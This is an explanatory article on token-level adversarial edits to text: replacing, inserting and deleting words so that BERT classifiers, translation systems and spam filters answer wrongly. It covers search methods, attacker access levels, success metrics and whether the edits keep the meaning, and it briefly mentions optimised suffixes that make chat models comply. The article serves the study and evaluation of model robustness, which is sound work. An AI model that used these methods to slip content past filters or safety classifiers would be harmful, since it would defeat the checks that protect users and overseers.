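# Token-level adversarial edits to text: replacing, inserting and deleting words while keeping the meaning

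## What a token-level adversarial edit is

A token-level adversarial edit is a small change to the wording of a text, usually to one word or a few, that makes a language-processing model give a wrong answer even though a human reader would say the meaning is the same. Security researchers care about these edits because spammers and others want to get their text past automatic filters. Other people use the edits to diagnose models. If a classifier labels a review differently after a word is replaced with a synonym, the classifier is probably relying on something other than what the reviewer meant.

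Token-level edits are one way to make adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Most research on adversarial examples has dealt with images, where the change can be too faint to see. In text, anyone who compares the two versions will see the change. Researchers therefore have to argue that it doesn't affect the meaning, and much of the research examines whether it does.

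*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a short film review. It used a version of BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018, with extra training on film reviews from the site Rotten Tomatoes. The model correctly classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative. An automated search then changed "film" to "films", and the model classified the review as positive. (The caption under the example reverses the two answers, but the original sentence is clearly negative.) The plural is slightly odd English and may change the advice slightly, but the review is still negative.

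### Tokens, words and subwords

A token is the unit that an edit acts on, and in most of this literature it is a word. BERT and its successors, however, process text as subwords, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary (about 30,000 of them for BERT). A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into these pieces, keeping common words whole and dividing rarer ones.

Editing one word can change several subwords. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) shows a BERT sentiment classifier that rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, then negative with 100% confidence after "spotless" replaced "perfect". Suppose the tokenizer keeps "perfect" whole but splits "spotless" into "spot" and "less". This one-word edit then replaces one subword with two and moves every later subword along by one position. A limit of one edit per text would allow the change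 if it applied to words, but not if it applied to subwords.

Some methods edit subwords directly. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, a survey by Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), gives the example of changing "fantastic" to "fantastical". Subword edits can also produce non-words. The TextAttack paper mentions attacks that replaced a piece of "aren't" with a complete word and produced "aren'too". From here on, "token" means a word unless the text says subword.

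### The three edits

Write the text as a sequence of tokens, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). There are three things to do to it.

- Replace: put another token where xᵢ stood. "Skip the film" becomes "Skip the movie", and the length stays at n.
- Insert: put a new token between two existing ones. "Skip the film" becomes "Skip the whole film", with n + 1 tokens.
- Delete: take xᵢ out. "Soundtrack cd" becomes "soundtrack", and n − 1 tokens remain.

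Roth and colleagues also list reordering tokens and merging two into one, but both can be made from replacements, insertions and deletions (a merge is a replacement plus a deletion). Replacement is by far the most common edit. Researchers count edits with the Hamming distance, which is the number of replacements that separate two texts of equal length, or the Levenshtein distance, which also counts insertions and deletions.

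Enough word replacements, insertions and deletions can turn any text into any other, and even one can reverse a text's meaning. Replacing one word turns "Skip the film" into "See the film", and a classifier that changes its prediction from negative to positive after that edit is correct. The definition of an adversarial edit therefore has to restrict the resulting text as well as the operations.

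### The problem stated formally

Let F be the target model, the one whose failure the attacker seeks, and let x be a text that F handles correctly, with answer y. In the formulation of Morris and colleagues, the attacker looks for a text x′ such that

G(F, x′) = true, and Cᵢ(x, x′) = true for every i from 1 to k.

G is the goal, which for a classifier is usually F(x′) ≠ y. Each Cᵢ is a constraint, a yes-or-no test that compares the edited text with the original. For example, a constraint might require that no more than a tenth of the words differ, or that an automatic similarity score stay above some minimum.

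The formula doesn't require that y still be the correct answer for x′. In practice it can't, because a program that could check this reliably would be a better classifier than F, and one would use it instead. The constraints stand in for this check, so their usefulness depends heavily on how well they track meaning.

*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) instead maximises the similarity S(x, x′) subject to the model giving a wrong answer. Under the yes-or-no formulation, a search can stop at the first text that passes every test, even if only barely. Here, the search keeps looking for the text closest to the original that the model gets wrong, until its budget runs out.

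Even a short text can be edited in many ways. The Philip Glass review has ten words. If each word has a candidate set (the tokens allowed as replacements at that position) of 50 synonyms, the number Maheshwary and colleagues use, there are 500 ways to replace one word and 112,500 ways to replace exactly two. Allowing any number of replacements gives 51¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, possible texts, so attacks try only a fraction of them.

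### Four parts of every method

TextAttack is an open-source Python library, and its design rests on the observation that any such method has four parts:

- a goal function, which decides whether the attack has succeeded;
- a transformation, which takes a text and returns the edited versions on offer;
- constraints, which throw out the versions that have drifted too far;
- a search method, which decides what to try next and when to stop.

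Morris and colleagues rebuilt 16 published attacks this way. One is TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues published in 2019 and which later papers very often use for comparison. Its goal is to make the model output any wrong label. Its transformation replaces a word with a neighbour in a space of word vectors where synonyms lie close together. Its constraints require the two words to be close enough in that space and to share a part of speech. The edited text as a whole must also be similar enough to the original, as measured by a sentence encoder (a model that turns a sentence into a vector), and function words such as "the" must stay unchanged. The search ranks the words by how much each affects the model's output, then tries replacing them in that order.

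The division is useful mainly because published attacks tend to differ in just one or two parts. Roth and colleagues complain that earlier surveys, by sorting whole attacks into categories, made them look more different than they are. TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing published attacks in their original form, since each sets its own thresholds. A higher success rate may come from a better search, or only from constraints that allow worse texts.

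The goal of an edit depends on the task, and four tasks account for most of the experiments. In sentiment classification, a model labels a review as positive or negative. In news topic classification, it assigns an article to a subject such as sport or business. In entailment, it classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. In translation, it produces text in another language, so there is no label to flip.

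In classification tasks, an attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. With only two labels, the two are equivalent. In translation, an attacker may instead try to lower the quality score of the output, change every word of it, or make a chosen word appear in it. Roth and colleagues use an example of the last kind, from an attack by Wallace and colleagues on an English-to-German system. The system translated "Save me it's over 100°F" correctly, but after the attack changed 100°F to 102°F, the German gave the temperature as 22°C, a mild temperature.

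That attack met its goal, since the planted temperature appeared. But it also changed a fact in the source sentence. Roth and colleagues note that a constraint on meaning would have rejected this edit, but would have allowed replacing "over" with "above". The error in the German is just as alarming, but the edit is not strictly an adversarial example, because it also changed what the correct translation should be.

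### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in how much of the target model they need. The most generous assumption is full access, which gives the attacker gradients. A model's loss is a number that measures how wrong its answer is, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the vectors that represent the tokens tells the attacker which changes would raise it. If a replacement moves the input vectors from **x** to **x**′, the estimated rise in loss is the dot product

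∂l/∂**x** · (**x**′ − **x**).

One backward pass through the model is enough to rank every possible replacement this way. The estimate is crude because it assumes that the loss is linear around **x** and that changing one token doesn't alter the effect of changing another. Roth and colleagues doubt that either assumption holds in most cases, but observe that the searches usually succeed anyway. Researchers call these attacks white-box because they use the model's internals, which black-box attacks do not.

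An attacker who can see only confidence scores submits texts and gets back a probability for each label. This is slower, but the scores still help show which words matter. If deleting a word lowers the classifier's probability for "positive" from 99% to 70%, that word is a good one to edit first. TextFooler works this way.

An attacker who sees only the model's label learns nothing from an edit until that label changes. Maheshwary and colleagues therefore start by replacing randomly chosen words with random synonyms, up to 30% of the text, until the label changes. They then restore as many original words as they can while keeping the label wrong, and use a genetic algorithm, which builds new texts from the best ones so far, to find closer synonyms for the words that remain changed.

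Researchers disagree somewhat about how much access is realistic. Maheshwary and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker can see confidence scores. *Learning to Attack* (2020) rules out access to gradients for most real systems but treats access to either scores or labels as plausible. It sorts attacks in the same way but adds a class of blind attacks, which get no feedback. An attacker can also train a substitute model to imitate the target, attack the substitute with full access, and hope that the same texts fool both.

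### How researchers measure an attack

Papers on these edits often report four numbers, which are defined below using ten invented texts. A query is one submission of a text to the target model.

| Text | Words | Model right before the attack? | Result of the attack | Words edited | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | yes | model fails | 1 | 14 |
| 2 | 20 | yes | model fails | 1 | 25 |
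| 3 | 15 | no | no attack | – | – |
| 4 | 25 | yes | model fails | 5 | 60 |
| 5 | 40 | yes | attack gives up | – | 110 |
| 6 | 12 | yes | model fails | 3 | 30 |
| 7 | 20 | yes | model fails | 5 | 41 |
| 8 | 30 | no | no attack | – | – |
| 9 | 50 | yes | attack gives up | – | 190 |
| 10 | 100 | yes | model fails | 5 | 130 |

The attack success rate is the share of correctly handled texts for which the attack finds an accepted edit that makes the model fail. Here it is 6 of 8, or 75%. Texts 3 and 8 don't count because the model got them wrong before any edits.

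After-attack accuracy is the share of all texts that the model still gets right, here 2 of 10, or 20%. It equals the original accuracy times one minus the success rate (0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2), so a low after-attack accuracy may be partly due to low accuracy before the attack.

The perturbation rate is the share of words edited. The six successful attacks have rates of 10%, 5%, 20%, 25%, 25% and 5%, which average 15%. Dividing the 20 edited words by the 187 words in those texts gives 10.7%, because text 10, which is long, then counts for more. The average query count is 50 over the successful attacks and 75 over all eight attempts. Papers don't always state which version of these figures they report.

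TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* reports a real run on 200 texts, 43 of which the model already got wrong. The attack succeeded on 128 of the remaining 157, a success rate of 81.5%. That left 29 of the 200 texts correctly classified, an after-attack accuracy of 14.5%. On average, the attack changed 15.5% of the words and used 32.7 queries. The page describes these as averages over "157 successful attacks", but 157 is the number of attempts, so it is unclear which texts they include.

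Success and perturbation rates should also be read together. When Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler from their library against BERT in 2020, it succeeded on 88.7% of single-sentence film reviews and changed 18.7% of the words. On news articles it succeeded on 79.5% and changed 23.5% of the words, which is a lot for an edit that is supposed to keep the meaning the same.

None of the four numbers measures whether an edit keeps the text's meaning. Suppose human readers decide that two of the six successful texts in the table have changed meaning. The attack success rate is still 75%, but only the four texts that readers confirm are valid examples, so the share of correctly handled texts with a valid example is 50%.

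### From spam filters to neural networks

The practice is older than the models it now targets. *TCAB* (2022), a benchmark of attacks on text classifiers, traces it to spammers evading filters nearly twenty years earlier. The filters of that time learned from past mail how strongly each word pointed to spam. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, set out why this was exploitable. A naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind, scores a message by a sum:

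log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legit)],

and blocks it if the sum exceeds a threshold. A word that is more common in legitimate mail than in spam contributes a negative term. Add enough such words and the total drops below the threshold, while the advertisement itself stays exactly as it was.

Spammers have difficulty knowing which words to add to get a message past a filter. John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, tested this attack for a talk at MIT in 2004. When he added random words, only 0.04% of the messages got through, as he recalls in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006). He then gave the attacker feedback by putting a remote image in each message that revealed whether it had arrived. A second filter learned from the words in the messages that got through. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set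 of words that worked. Blocking remote images was enough to stop the attack.

Lowd and Meek measured how much feedback from a spam filter helps an attacker, using filters trained on about 500,000 messages from Hotmail users. An attacker who made no queries and chose words that were frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam had to add 112 words to get half of the blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter. With about 3,000 queries, the attacker needed 59 words, and with about 62,000, 29 words. Lowd and Meek also tested a maximum entropy filter, which fits its word weights directly to the task of telling spam from legitimate mail. It let through 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter in normal use, but an attacker with about 69,000 queries needed only nine words to get half of the blocked spam past it.

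Spammers could add stray words under an advertisement without changing its meaning, since readers could ignore them. Preserving meaning became harder when researchers turned to neural networks and began to edit the sentences themselves. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues used gradients to choose word replacements that misled recurrent networks, which process a text one word after another. Roth and colleagues class this among the attacks that accept any replacement, though Morris and colleagues class it as synonym substitution. In 2017 Liang and colleagues used gradients to find the positions that mattered most, and inserted, deleted or replaced material there. At the end of that year, Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced HotFlip, which picks the single character whose change would raise the loss most and can be extended to whole words.

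Samanta and Mehta, also in 2017, combined synonym replacement with adding and removing words. For film reviews, they favoured replacements that were common in the film's genre and also appeared in reviews with the opposite verdict. Lowd and Meek's spammer used words from legitimate mail in a similar way, but Samanta and Mehta's replacements also had to fit into the sentence.

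## What it means to keep the meaning

A replacement can fit its sentence and still change the meaning. Researchers who call an edit "meaning-preserving" may be applying any of five requirements, often several together: the edited text should mean the same as the original, have the same correct answer, be just as grammatical, stay close to the original wording, and not look tampered with.

Morris and colleagues separate four of these requirements and treat the correct answer as normally following from the meaning. But an edit can preserve one without the other, so it helps to list them separately. Each edit below breaks one requirement. All but one start from the review "The plot is thin, but the acting is wonderful", which a sentiment classifier should label positive.

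| Requirement broken | Edited text | Why the others hold |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | The plot is thin, but the music is wonderful | One word differs, and the review is still positive |
| Same correct answer | "Why do you weep?" becomes "Wherefore do you weep?" | The question is the same, but the task is to date the English |
| Grammaticality | The plot are thin, but the acting is wonderful | Readers understand it and will assume a slip |
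| Closeness in wording | The story is slight, yet the performances are superb | It is a natural paraphrase |
| Not looking tampered with | The plot is thin, but the thespianism is wonderful | It is grammatical and means the same, but hardly anyone writes this |

The second row needs a different task because no edit can turn a favourable review into an unfavourable one and leave its meaning alone.

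Real edits rarely break just one requirement. Morris and colleagues' example of a large edit distance, "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?", would also make any reader suspicious. Suspicion depends on the setting, too. They point out that a sentence that seems normal in a kindergartner's homework might not seem normal in an academic paper.

### Which attackers need which requirement

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sort attackers by what they are free to submit. Most of their cases involve images or sound:

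- Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get that particular match past a copyright filter. The streamer can crop the picture or alter it visibly, because the viewers are on the streamer's side, but they must still be able to enjoy the fight.
- Someone who hides a command to a voice assistant in a television advertisement can use any audio, provided that people in the room find it innocuous.
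- A spammer can write any message that delivers the advertisement, and a malware author can write any program that does the intended damage.
- A thief who wants to fool the face recognition on a stolen phone can show it anything.

Gilmer and colleagues also describe a fifth attacker, who must alter a given input so slightly that no human could detect the change. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make such undetectable changes and found no compelling example, although much of the research on defending image classifiers assumed a similar attacker.

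Morris and colleagues adapt the streaming case to text, using the example of an illegally distributed PDF. Its readers know that someone has altered the document and don't mind as long as the meaning is the same. A student trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker also needs correct grammar, and if a teacher will read the essay, it must not look odd. A spammer needs neither correct grammar nor natural-looking text, and may not have an original text to stay close to.

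None of these people needs a small edit distance for its own sake. A small distance matters more to researchers, who may want to trace a failure to particular words or prove that a model withstands every edit up to a certain size. Someone who is only diagnosing a model needs the least, because they only have to know the correct answer for the edited text.

### The argument that attacks rely on

When an attack finishes, the researcher knows that the model's answer has changed. Concluding that the model is wrong takes an argument, which papers often leave implicit:

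1. The edit kept the meaning.
2. If the meaning stays the same, so does the correct answer.
3. The model gave the correct answer before the edit and a different one after it.
4. Therefore the model is now wrong.

The attack establishes step 3 by querying the model. The first two steps are assumptions, and both have exceptions.

### When the same meaning has a different correct answer

Morris and colleagues give the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore", a synonym that was much more common centuries ago. If the task is to classify a passage as Modern or Early Modern English, the replacement keeps the meaning but can change the correct label, so a model that changes its answer may be right.

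Register, a text's level of formality, causes the same problem. Edmonds and Hirst note in *Near-Synonymy and Lexical Choice* (2002) that "drunk" and "inebriated" differ mainly in formality. A model that classifies texts as formal or informal should be sensitive to replacing one with the other.

Edits are harder to judge when the task is to identify who wrote a text. Suppose an attacker replaces a few plain words in a letter with formal ones that the writer would never have used. The same person still wrote almost all of the letter, so a model that now names someone else is technically wrong. But the attacker has altered the evidence that the model was supposed to use, and a human expert might well make the same mistake. The failure is useful evidence that someone can disguise a writing style, but it doesn't show that the model misread the letter.

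Step 2 is therefore fairly safe for tasks where the answer depends only on what the text means, such as sentiment, topic and entailment, but unsafe where the answer depends on wording. Translation is somewhere in between, since a good translator would try to render "drunk" and "inebriated" differently.

The temperature example from the previous section fails in another way, at step 1 of the argument, because changing 100°F to 102°F changed the meaning. The example comes from *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (Wallace, Stern and Song, 2020). They trained a model to imitate Google's translator, found the edit by attacking the imitation, and showed that it also worked on the real system in April 2020.

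The argument's conclusion is still true. A correct translation of the edited sentence would give 102°F or about 39°C, and the system gave 22°C. We know this because we can work out the right answer directly from the edited sentence, without inferring it from the original. This is easy for one sentence, but when an attack generates thousands, nobody checks each one this way, so the results depend on the argument.

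### Whether the edit kept the meaning

Attacks that replace words usually look for synonyms. Edmonds and Hirst define absolute synonyms as words that could replace each other wherever they share a sense, with no change in truth, effect or meaning. They argue that such pairs are very rare, and mostly limited to dialect variants and technical terms, such as "groundhog" and "woodchuck". Most of what a thesaurus offers is near-synonyms, which they say differ in four broad ways:

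- In what they denote. A fib is deliberate but trivial, while someone might tell an untruth out of ignorance.
- In style, which includes force as well as formality. "Annihilate" is a stronger word than "ruin".
- In attitude. The same person can be "skinny" to a critic and "slim" to an admirer.
- In how they combine with other words. A door can be open or ajar, but "the ajar door" is not English.

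The last of these differences mostly breaks the requirement of grammaticality and leaves the meaning intact. The others change the meaning a little, and whether that matters depends on the task. Replacing "ruined" with "annihilated" in a hostile film review won't change the correct label if the only labels are positive and negative, but it might if they are one to five stars. Replacing "skinny" with "slim" could turn an unkind remark in a news article into a compliment without changing the article's topic.

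Negation is a problem even for replacements that look safe. "She owns a poodle" implies "She owns a dog", so replacing "poodle" with "dog" loses detail but keeps the sentence true. Negation reverses the implication. If she owns only a terrier, "She doesn't own a poodle" is true, but replacing "poodle" with "dog" makes it false. An attack that looks up replacements for each word without checking the sentence will list "dog" as a candidate in both cases.

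Quantifiers such as "few" and "at most two" reverse the implication in the same way, and they are easy to change. "Few critics liked it" is a bad sign for a film, but inserting one word gives "A few critics liked it", which is mildly encouraging. Numbers are even harder to replace because they have no near-synonyms apart from other ways of writing them, such as "a dozen" for "twelve". Any other number states a different fact. A change of two degrees Fahrenheit matters little to readers if the number is the temperature on a hot day, but a good deal if it is a patient's temperature.

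This causes the most trouble in entailment, where the label often depends on these details. "At most two dogs barked" implies "At most two poodles barked". Suppose an attack replaces "dogs" with "hounds" in the first sentence, since a thesaurus might list them as synonyms. It no longer implies the second, because poodles aren't hounds and any number of them might have barked. A model that changes its answer from "implies" to "neither" is correct, but the attack would count the change as a success.

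Some published attacks have failed to keep the meaning. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) discusses phrases that earlier researchers had optimised to change a model's prediction across many inputs. In entailment tasks, adding these phrases also changed the meaning of the texts, so the model's new predictions were correct.

Word replacements that are each plausible on their own can together take a text far from its original meaning. In a TextFooler example reproduced by Morris and colleagues, a review praised a film's makers for "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", which the attack changed to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, which is arguably the correct label for the edited review.

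Human raters have judged that many other adversarial examples do not keep the meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports an evaluation in which only 7% did, and the figure was 11% in an evaluation from *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024). Because it is difficult to keep the meaning when editing words, *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) uses character edits instead.

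*perturber* (Tran, 2026) catalogues 68 kinds of edit and measures how often they keep the meaning by asking a language model to judge whether each edited text still means the same as the original. Changes to formatting scored 1.00, while word-level edits, which include typos, dropped words and synonyms, scored 0.74. The judge is fallible, and accepted one edit that turned "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France".

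### When the correct answer survives a change of meaning

In this argument, keeping the meaning matters only because it keeps the correct answer the same. If a researcher can show directly that the correct answer hasn't changed, that proves the model made a mistake, even if the meaning did change. For most tasks this is a weaker test, because many changes of meaning don't change the label. For example, a positive review stays positive if it is edited to praise the music instead of the acting.

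In an extreme case from *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), a paper on detecting machine-written text, a machine had written that a Scottish constituency proposal was "adopted at Holyrood on 1 May 2004". BERT-Attack, which uses a masked language model to suggest replacements, changed about 21% of the words and reversed a central fact by turning "adopted" into "abolished". The detector then classified the text as human-written. This was presumably still an error, because a machine had written most of the text.

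In the same comparison, a synonym attack called PWWS also fooled the detector. It changed the date to "1 Probability 2004", probably because it treated the month as the verb "may". So the correct answer also stayed the same when an edit broke the text's grammar and sense.

The weaker test, which checks only the label, is enough to show that a model made an error, but not that an edit would serve an attacker who has something to communicate. Someone who wants to get a false claim past a misinformation filter gains nothing if the edited text no longer makes the claim, even if an expert would still label it false. Papers that count valid examples therefore need to state whether readers confirmed the meaning or only the label.

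Some of the edits in Tran's catalogue add a persona or an expression of urgency before a question. The question and its answer stay the same, but the judge often rated the message as changed. Tran considers this reasonable because the reader learns something new about the person asking.

### Weighing the input against the output

Unlike a label, which either changes or doesn't, a translation can get slightly worse. The edit can also slightly change the meaning of the source sentence, so evaluating an attack requires a way to compare the two changes. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) propose that an adversarial example should preserve meaning in the input and destroy it in the output. Without the first condition, they note, "he's very friendly" would count as a valid edit of "he's very adversarial".

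Let x be the source sentence, x′ the edited version, M the translation model and y a reference translation by a human. Write s_src(x, x′) for the similarity between the two source sentences and s_tgt(y, M(x)) for the similarity between the reference and the model's output, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The relative loss in the output is

d_tgt = [s_tgt(y, M(x)) − s_tgt(y, M(x′))] / s_tgt(y, M(x)),

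or 0 if the output didn't get worse. Dividing by the original score makes languages comparable, since a system that translates French well has further to fall than one that translates Czech badly. The attack's success is

S = s_src(x, x′) + d_tgt,

and the attack counts as successful if S > 1. This is the same as d_tgt > 1 − s_src, which means that the output lost more than the input did.

Michel and colleagues work through two French sentences using chrF, an automatic score that counts the short character sequences two texts share. The edits are misspellings, but the calculation is the same for token edits. In the first sentence, misspelling three words left the source with a similarity of 0.8089 to the original. The English output was reduced to the untranslated words "de plus", a relative loss of 0.8406. So S = 0.8089 + 0.8406 = 1.6495. The attack clearly succeeded, because it lowered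 the output's score by 84% and the input's similarity by only about 19%.

In the second, the misspellings left the short sentence "C'était en Juillet 1969" with a similarity of only 0.5446. The relative loss was 0, so S = 0.5446 and the attack failed. But the output went from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969", losing the month. The formula depends on its similarity measure, which did not register this loss because the reference translation happened to begin with "This is".

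The figures below, averaged over many sentences, show how the criterion affects ordinary token edits. They are for a French-to-English system with a whole-word vocabulary, after three replacements per sentence. The last column is the sum of the two before it.

| Replacement allowed | Input similarity | Relative loss in output | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| One of the 10 nearest words in the model's vector space | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
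| A misspelling of the original word | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

On this measure, replacing words damaged the source sentences at least as much as the translations. This held for every language pair and both model designs that Michel and colleagues tried with whole-word vocabularies. The comparison is somewhat unfair to synonyms, because they may share no letters with the words they replace. When Michel and colleagues scored the source sentences with METEOR, a measure that recognises synonyms, the nearest-word replacements scored better than misspellings for Czech and German, though not for French.

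The sum can also hide a large change in meaning. An edit that keeps 40% of the input and destroys 70% of the output scores 1.1 and passes, though few people would say that it kept the meaning. Michel and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both numbers and using the sum only where a paper needs a single figure. They say that the formula extends to classification with a different threshold. The threshold would have to change because a changed label makes d_tgt equal to 1, so any edit with a similarity above zero would pass.

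For human raters, they propose a scale from 0 (completely different, or meaningless) to 5. Levels 4 and 5 both require essentially equal meaning, but only 5 also requires natural wording. An average on this scale therefore mixes two of the five requirements, meaning and naturalness.

Michel's later thesis, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), mentions work that adapted the criterion from translation to semantic parsing, which converts sentences into formal queries, and other work that used the criterion's scores to train an attack by reinforcement learning.

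### Renaming variables in program code

In program code, step 1 can be a matter of proof. Take two programs to mean the same if they produce the same output for every input, and consider this Python function:

`def total(price, tax): return price + tax`

Renaming the variables gives

`def total(a, b): return a + b`

The two versions compute the same thing. Variable names only connect each use of a variable to its definition, and consistent renaming preserves those connections. This holds as long as the new names don't clash with names already in use and nothing outside the function refers to the old ones. A call such as `total(price=5, tax=1)` would break because it uses the old names. A program can check these conditions, at least in simple cases, so people don't have to judge whether the meaning survived. Renaming is one of many edits that keep a program working, and Gilmer and colleagues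 observe that malware authors have a vast range of them to choose from.

Judging meaning by comparing texts can go wrong even when the two versions are formally equivalent. Tran's catalogue includes rewrites of JSON Schema, a format for specifying which data a program will accept. Reordering the properties in a schema doesn't change what it accepts, but the judge compared the schemas as text and often rated such rewrites as changes of meaning. Tran cautions that this result rests on very few pairs.

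A proof can establish step 1 but not step 2. Renaming certainly doesn't change the correct answer when the task is to predict what a function returns. But it may change the answer when the task is to rate how readable the code is, because a human reader learns something from `price` and `tax` that they can't learn from `a` and `b`.

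## How token edits differ from misspellings, paraphrases and added strings

An attacker can replace words with synonyms, misspell them, rewrite the whole sentence, or add text to the unchanged sentence. Each method can change a model's answer while readers still get the message. The methods need different constraints and defences, and results for one often don't carry over to another. The table applies each method to a review from the previous section, "The plot is thin, but the acting is wonderful".

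| | Misspelling | Word replacement | Paraphrase | Added string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited text | The plot is thin, but the acting is wondreful | The plot is thin, but the acting is marvellous | There isn't much of a plot, but the cast give wonderful performances | The plot is thin, but the acting is wonderful plumb ninety oblast |
| Unit edited | One character | One word | The whole sentence | None of the original text |
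| Number of options | About 600 | 200 | No fixed list | About 27 trillion |
| What a reader notices | A slip | Little, if the word fits | Little, without the original to compare | Stray words |
| Constraints that make sense | Few character changes, still readable | Same meaning, correct grammar, few words changed | Same meaning, correct grammar | A maximum length |
| Defence to try first | Spelling correction | Training on replacements | Training on paraphrases | Filtering out improbable text |

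The count for misspellings uses the rules in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019). The attacker may swap two neighbouring letters, delete a letter, add one, or replace one with a letter next to it on the keyboard. The first and last letters must stay, because people can usually read a word with a jumbled middle. The attacker may not change short words or function words, so only "plot", "thin", "acting" and "wonderful" can be misspelled.

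With 50 synonyms for each of these four words, there are 200 single replacements, or about 6.8 million texts if any number of the four can change. Three subwords from a vocabulary of 30,000 can form about 27 trillion strings. An attacker can try all 600 misspellings, as Pruthi and colleagues did, but needs gradients or some other guide to find a good string to add. Paraphrases require a system to write them, and Morris and colleagues mention attacks that used machine translation or rewriting rules.

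Whether readers notice an edit also depends on how carefully they read and whether they know about the attack. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which studies attacks on language models that review scientific papers, reports that people often missed misspellings when they compared long articles. When they knew about the attack and read carefully, they located the misspellings with 96% accuracy. They were less accurate at locating TextFooler's synonyms.

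Morris and colleagues also compare what the attacks are supposed to preserve. Attacks that replace, insert or remove words should keep the meaning, the grammar and most of the wording, and the text should look unedited. Misspelling attacks don't have to keep the text grammatical, and paraphrase attacks don't have to stay close to the original wording. Morris and colleagues say that paraphrases preserve meaning by definition, whereas Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, say that rewriting a whole sentence makes the meaning hard to preserve. The definition covers only successful paraphrases, and a program can fail to produce one.

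An added string leaves the original sentence intact, but the string itself need not mean anything. For example, attackers append optimised suffixes to a request to make a chat model comply, with no constraint on meaning.

### Why each edit can change the answer

A model with a vocabulary of whole words replaces any word outside that vocabulary with a single "unknown" marker, so a misspelling effectively deletes the word. Pruthi and colleagues found that a subword model was more vulnerable, even though it still receives pieces of the word, because the attacker had more distinct inputs to choose from.

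They call this a model's sensitivity, which is the number of different inputs that a set of edits produces, divided by the number of edits. Suppose none of the 600 misspellings of the review is a real word. A whole-word model then receives only four different inputs, one for each word the attacker can turn into "unknown", so its sensitivity is below 1%. A subword model receives almost 600. In their experiments, changing one well-chosen character per sentence lowered the accuracy of a BERT sentiment classifier from 90.3% to 45.8%.

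A synonym works differently, because the model has usually seen the new word in training but has learned to weigh it differently. The naive Bayes sum from the first section gives a simple example. Suppose "wonderful" is six times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, "marvellous" only one and a half times, and "thin" four times as common in negative ones. If the other words are neutral, the original review scores ln 6 − ln 4 = 0.41, which is positive. Replacing "wonderful" with "marvellous" changes the score to ln 1.5 − ln 4 = −0.98, which is negative. A neural network combines words in a more complicated way, but it can also learn different associations for two synonyms.

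A paraphrase changes both the words and how they fit together, so it can be difficult to trace a failure to any one word. An added string keeps all the original evidence but outweighs it or distracts from it, like the words spammers add to their messages in the attacks Lowd and Meek studied.

The difference between misspellings and synonyms matters most for defence. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018) tested an automatic spelling corrector as a defence for a four-label classifier. The classifier's accuracy was 88% on the original texts and 12–15% after the attacks. Correcting the spelling first raised accuracy to 82% when the attack had inserted one letter into each chosen word, but only to 62% when it had deleted one letter and 34% when it had deleted two.

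Spelling correctors offer little defense against synonyms, which are already spelled correctly. *TextBugger* (2018) describes an attack that mixes misspellings with word replacements, and a commercial spelling checker corrected almost none of the replacements. The paper points out that an attacker who expects a spelling checker can use more replacements. Pruthi and colleagues did better against misspellings with a network that guesses each intended word from its letters and the words around it. The network restored the BERT classifier's accuracy to 75%, but a correctly spelled synonym contains no error for it to correct.

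### Random typing errors and current models

The results above are for classifiers from 2018 and 2019. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer language models on reading comprehension (BoolQ), physical common sense (PIQA), choosing the likeliest continuation of a text (HellaSwag) and school mathematics (GSM8K). In one version of the questions, about 10% of the words had a letter replaced with one from a neighbouring key. In another, about 10% had two adjacent letters swapped. A third version kept the original words and inserted fillers such as "um" and "you know".

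They chose the words and letters at random, so their experiment measures tolerance of typing errors. An attacker who searched for the worst errors would presumably lower accuracy more. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four sets.

| Model | No errors | Neighbouring keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
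| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4% | 68.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 55.0% | 53.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8% | 47.6% | 45.9% |

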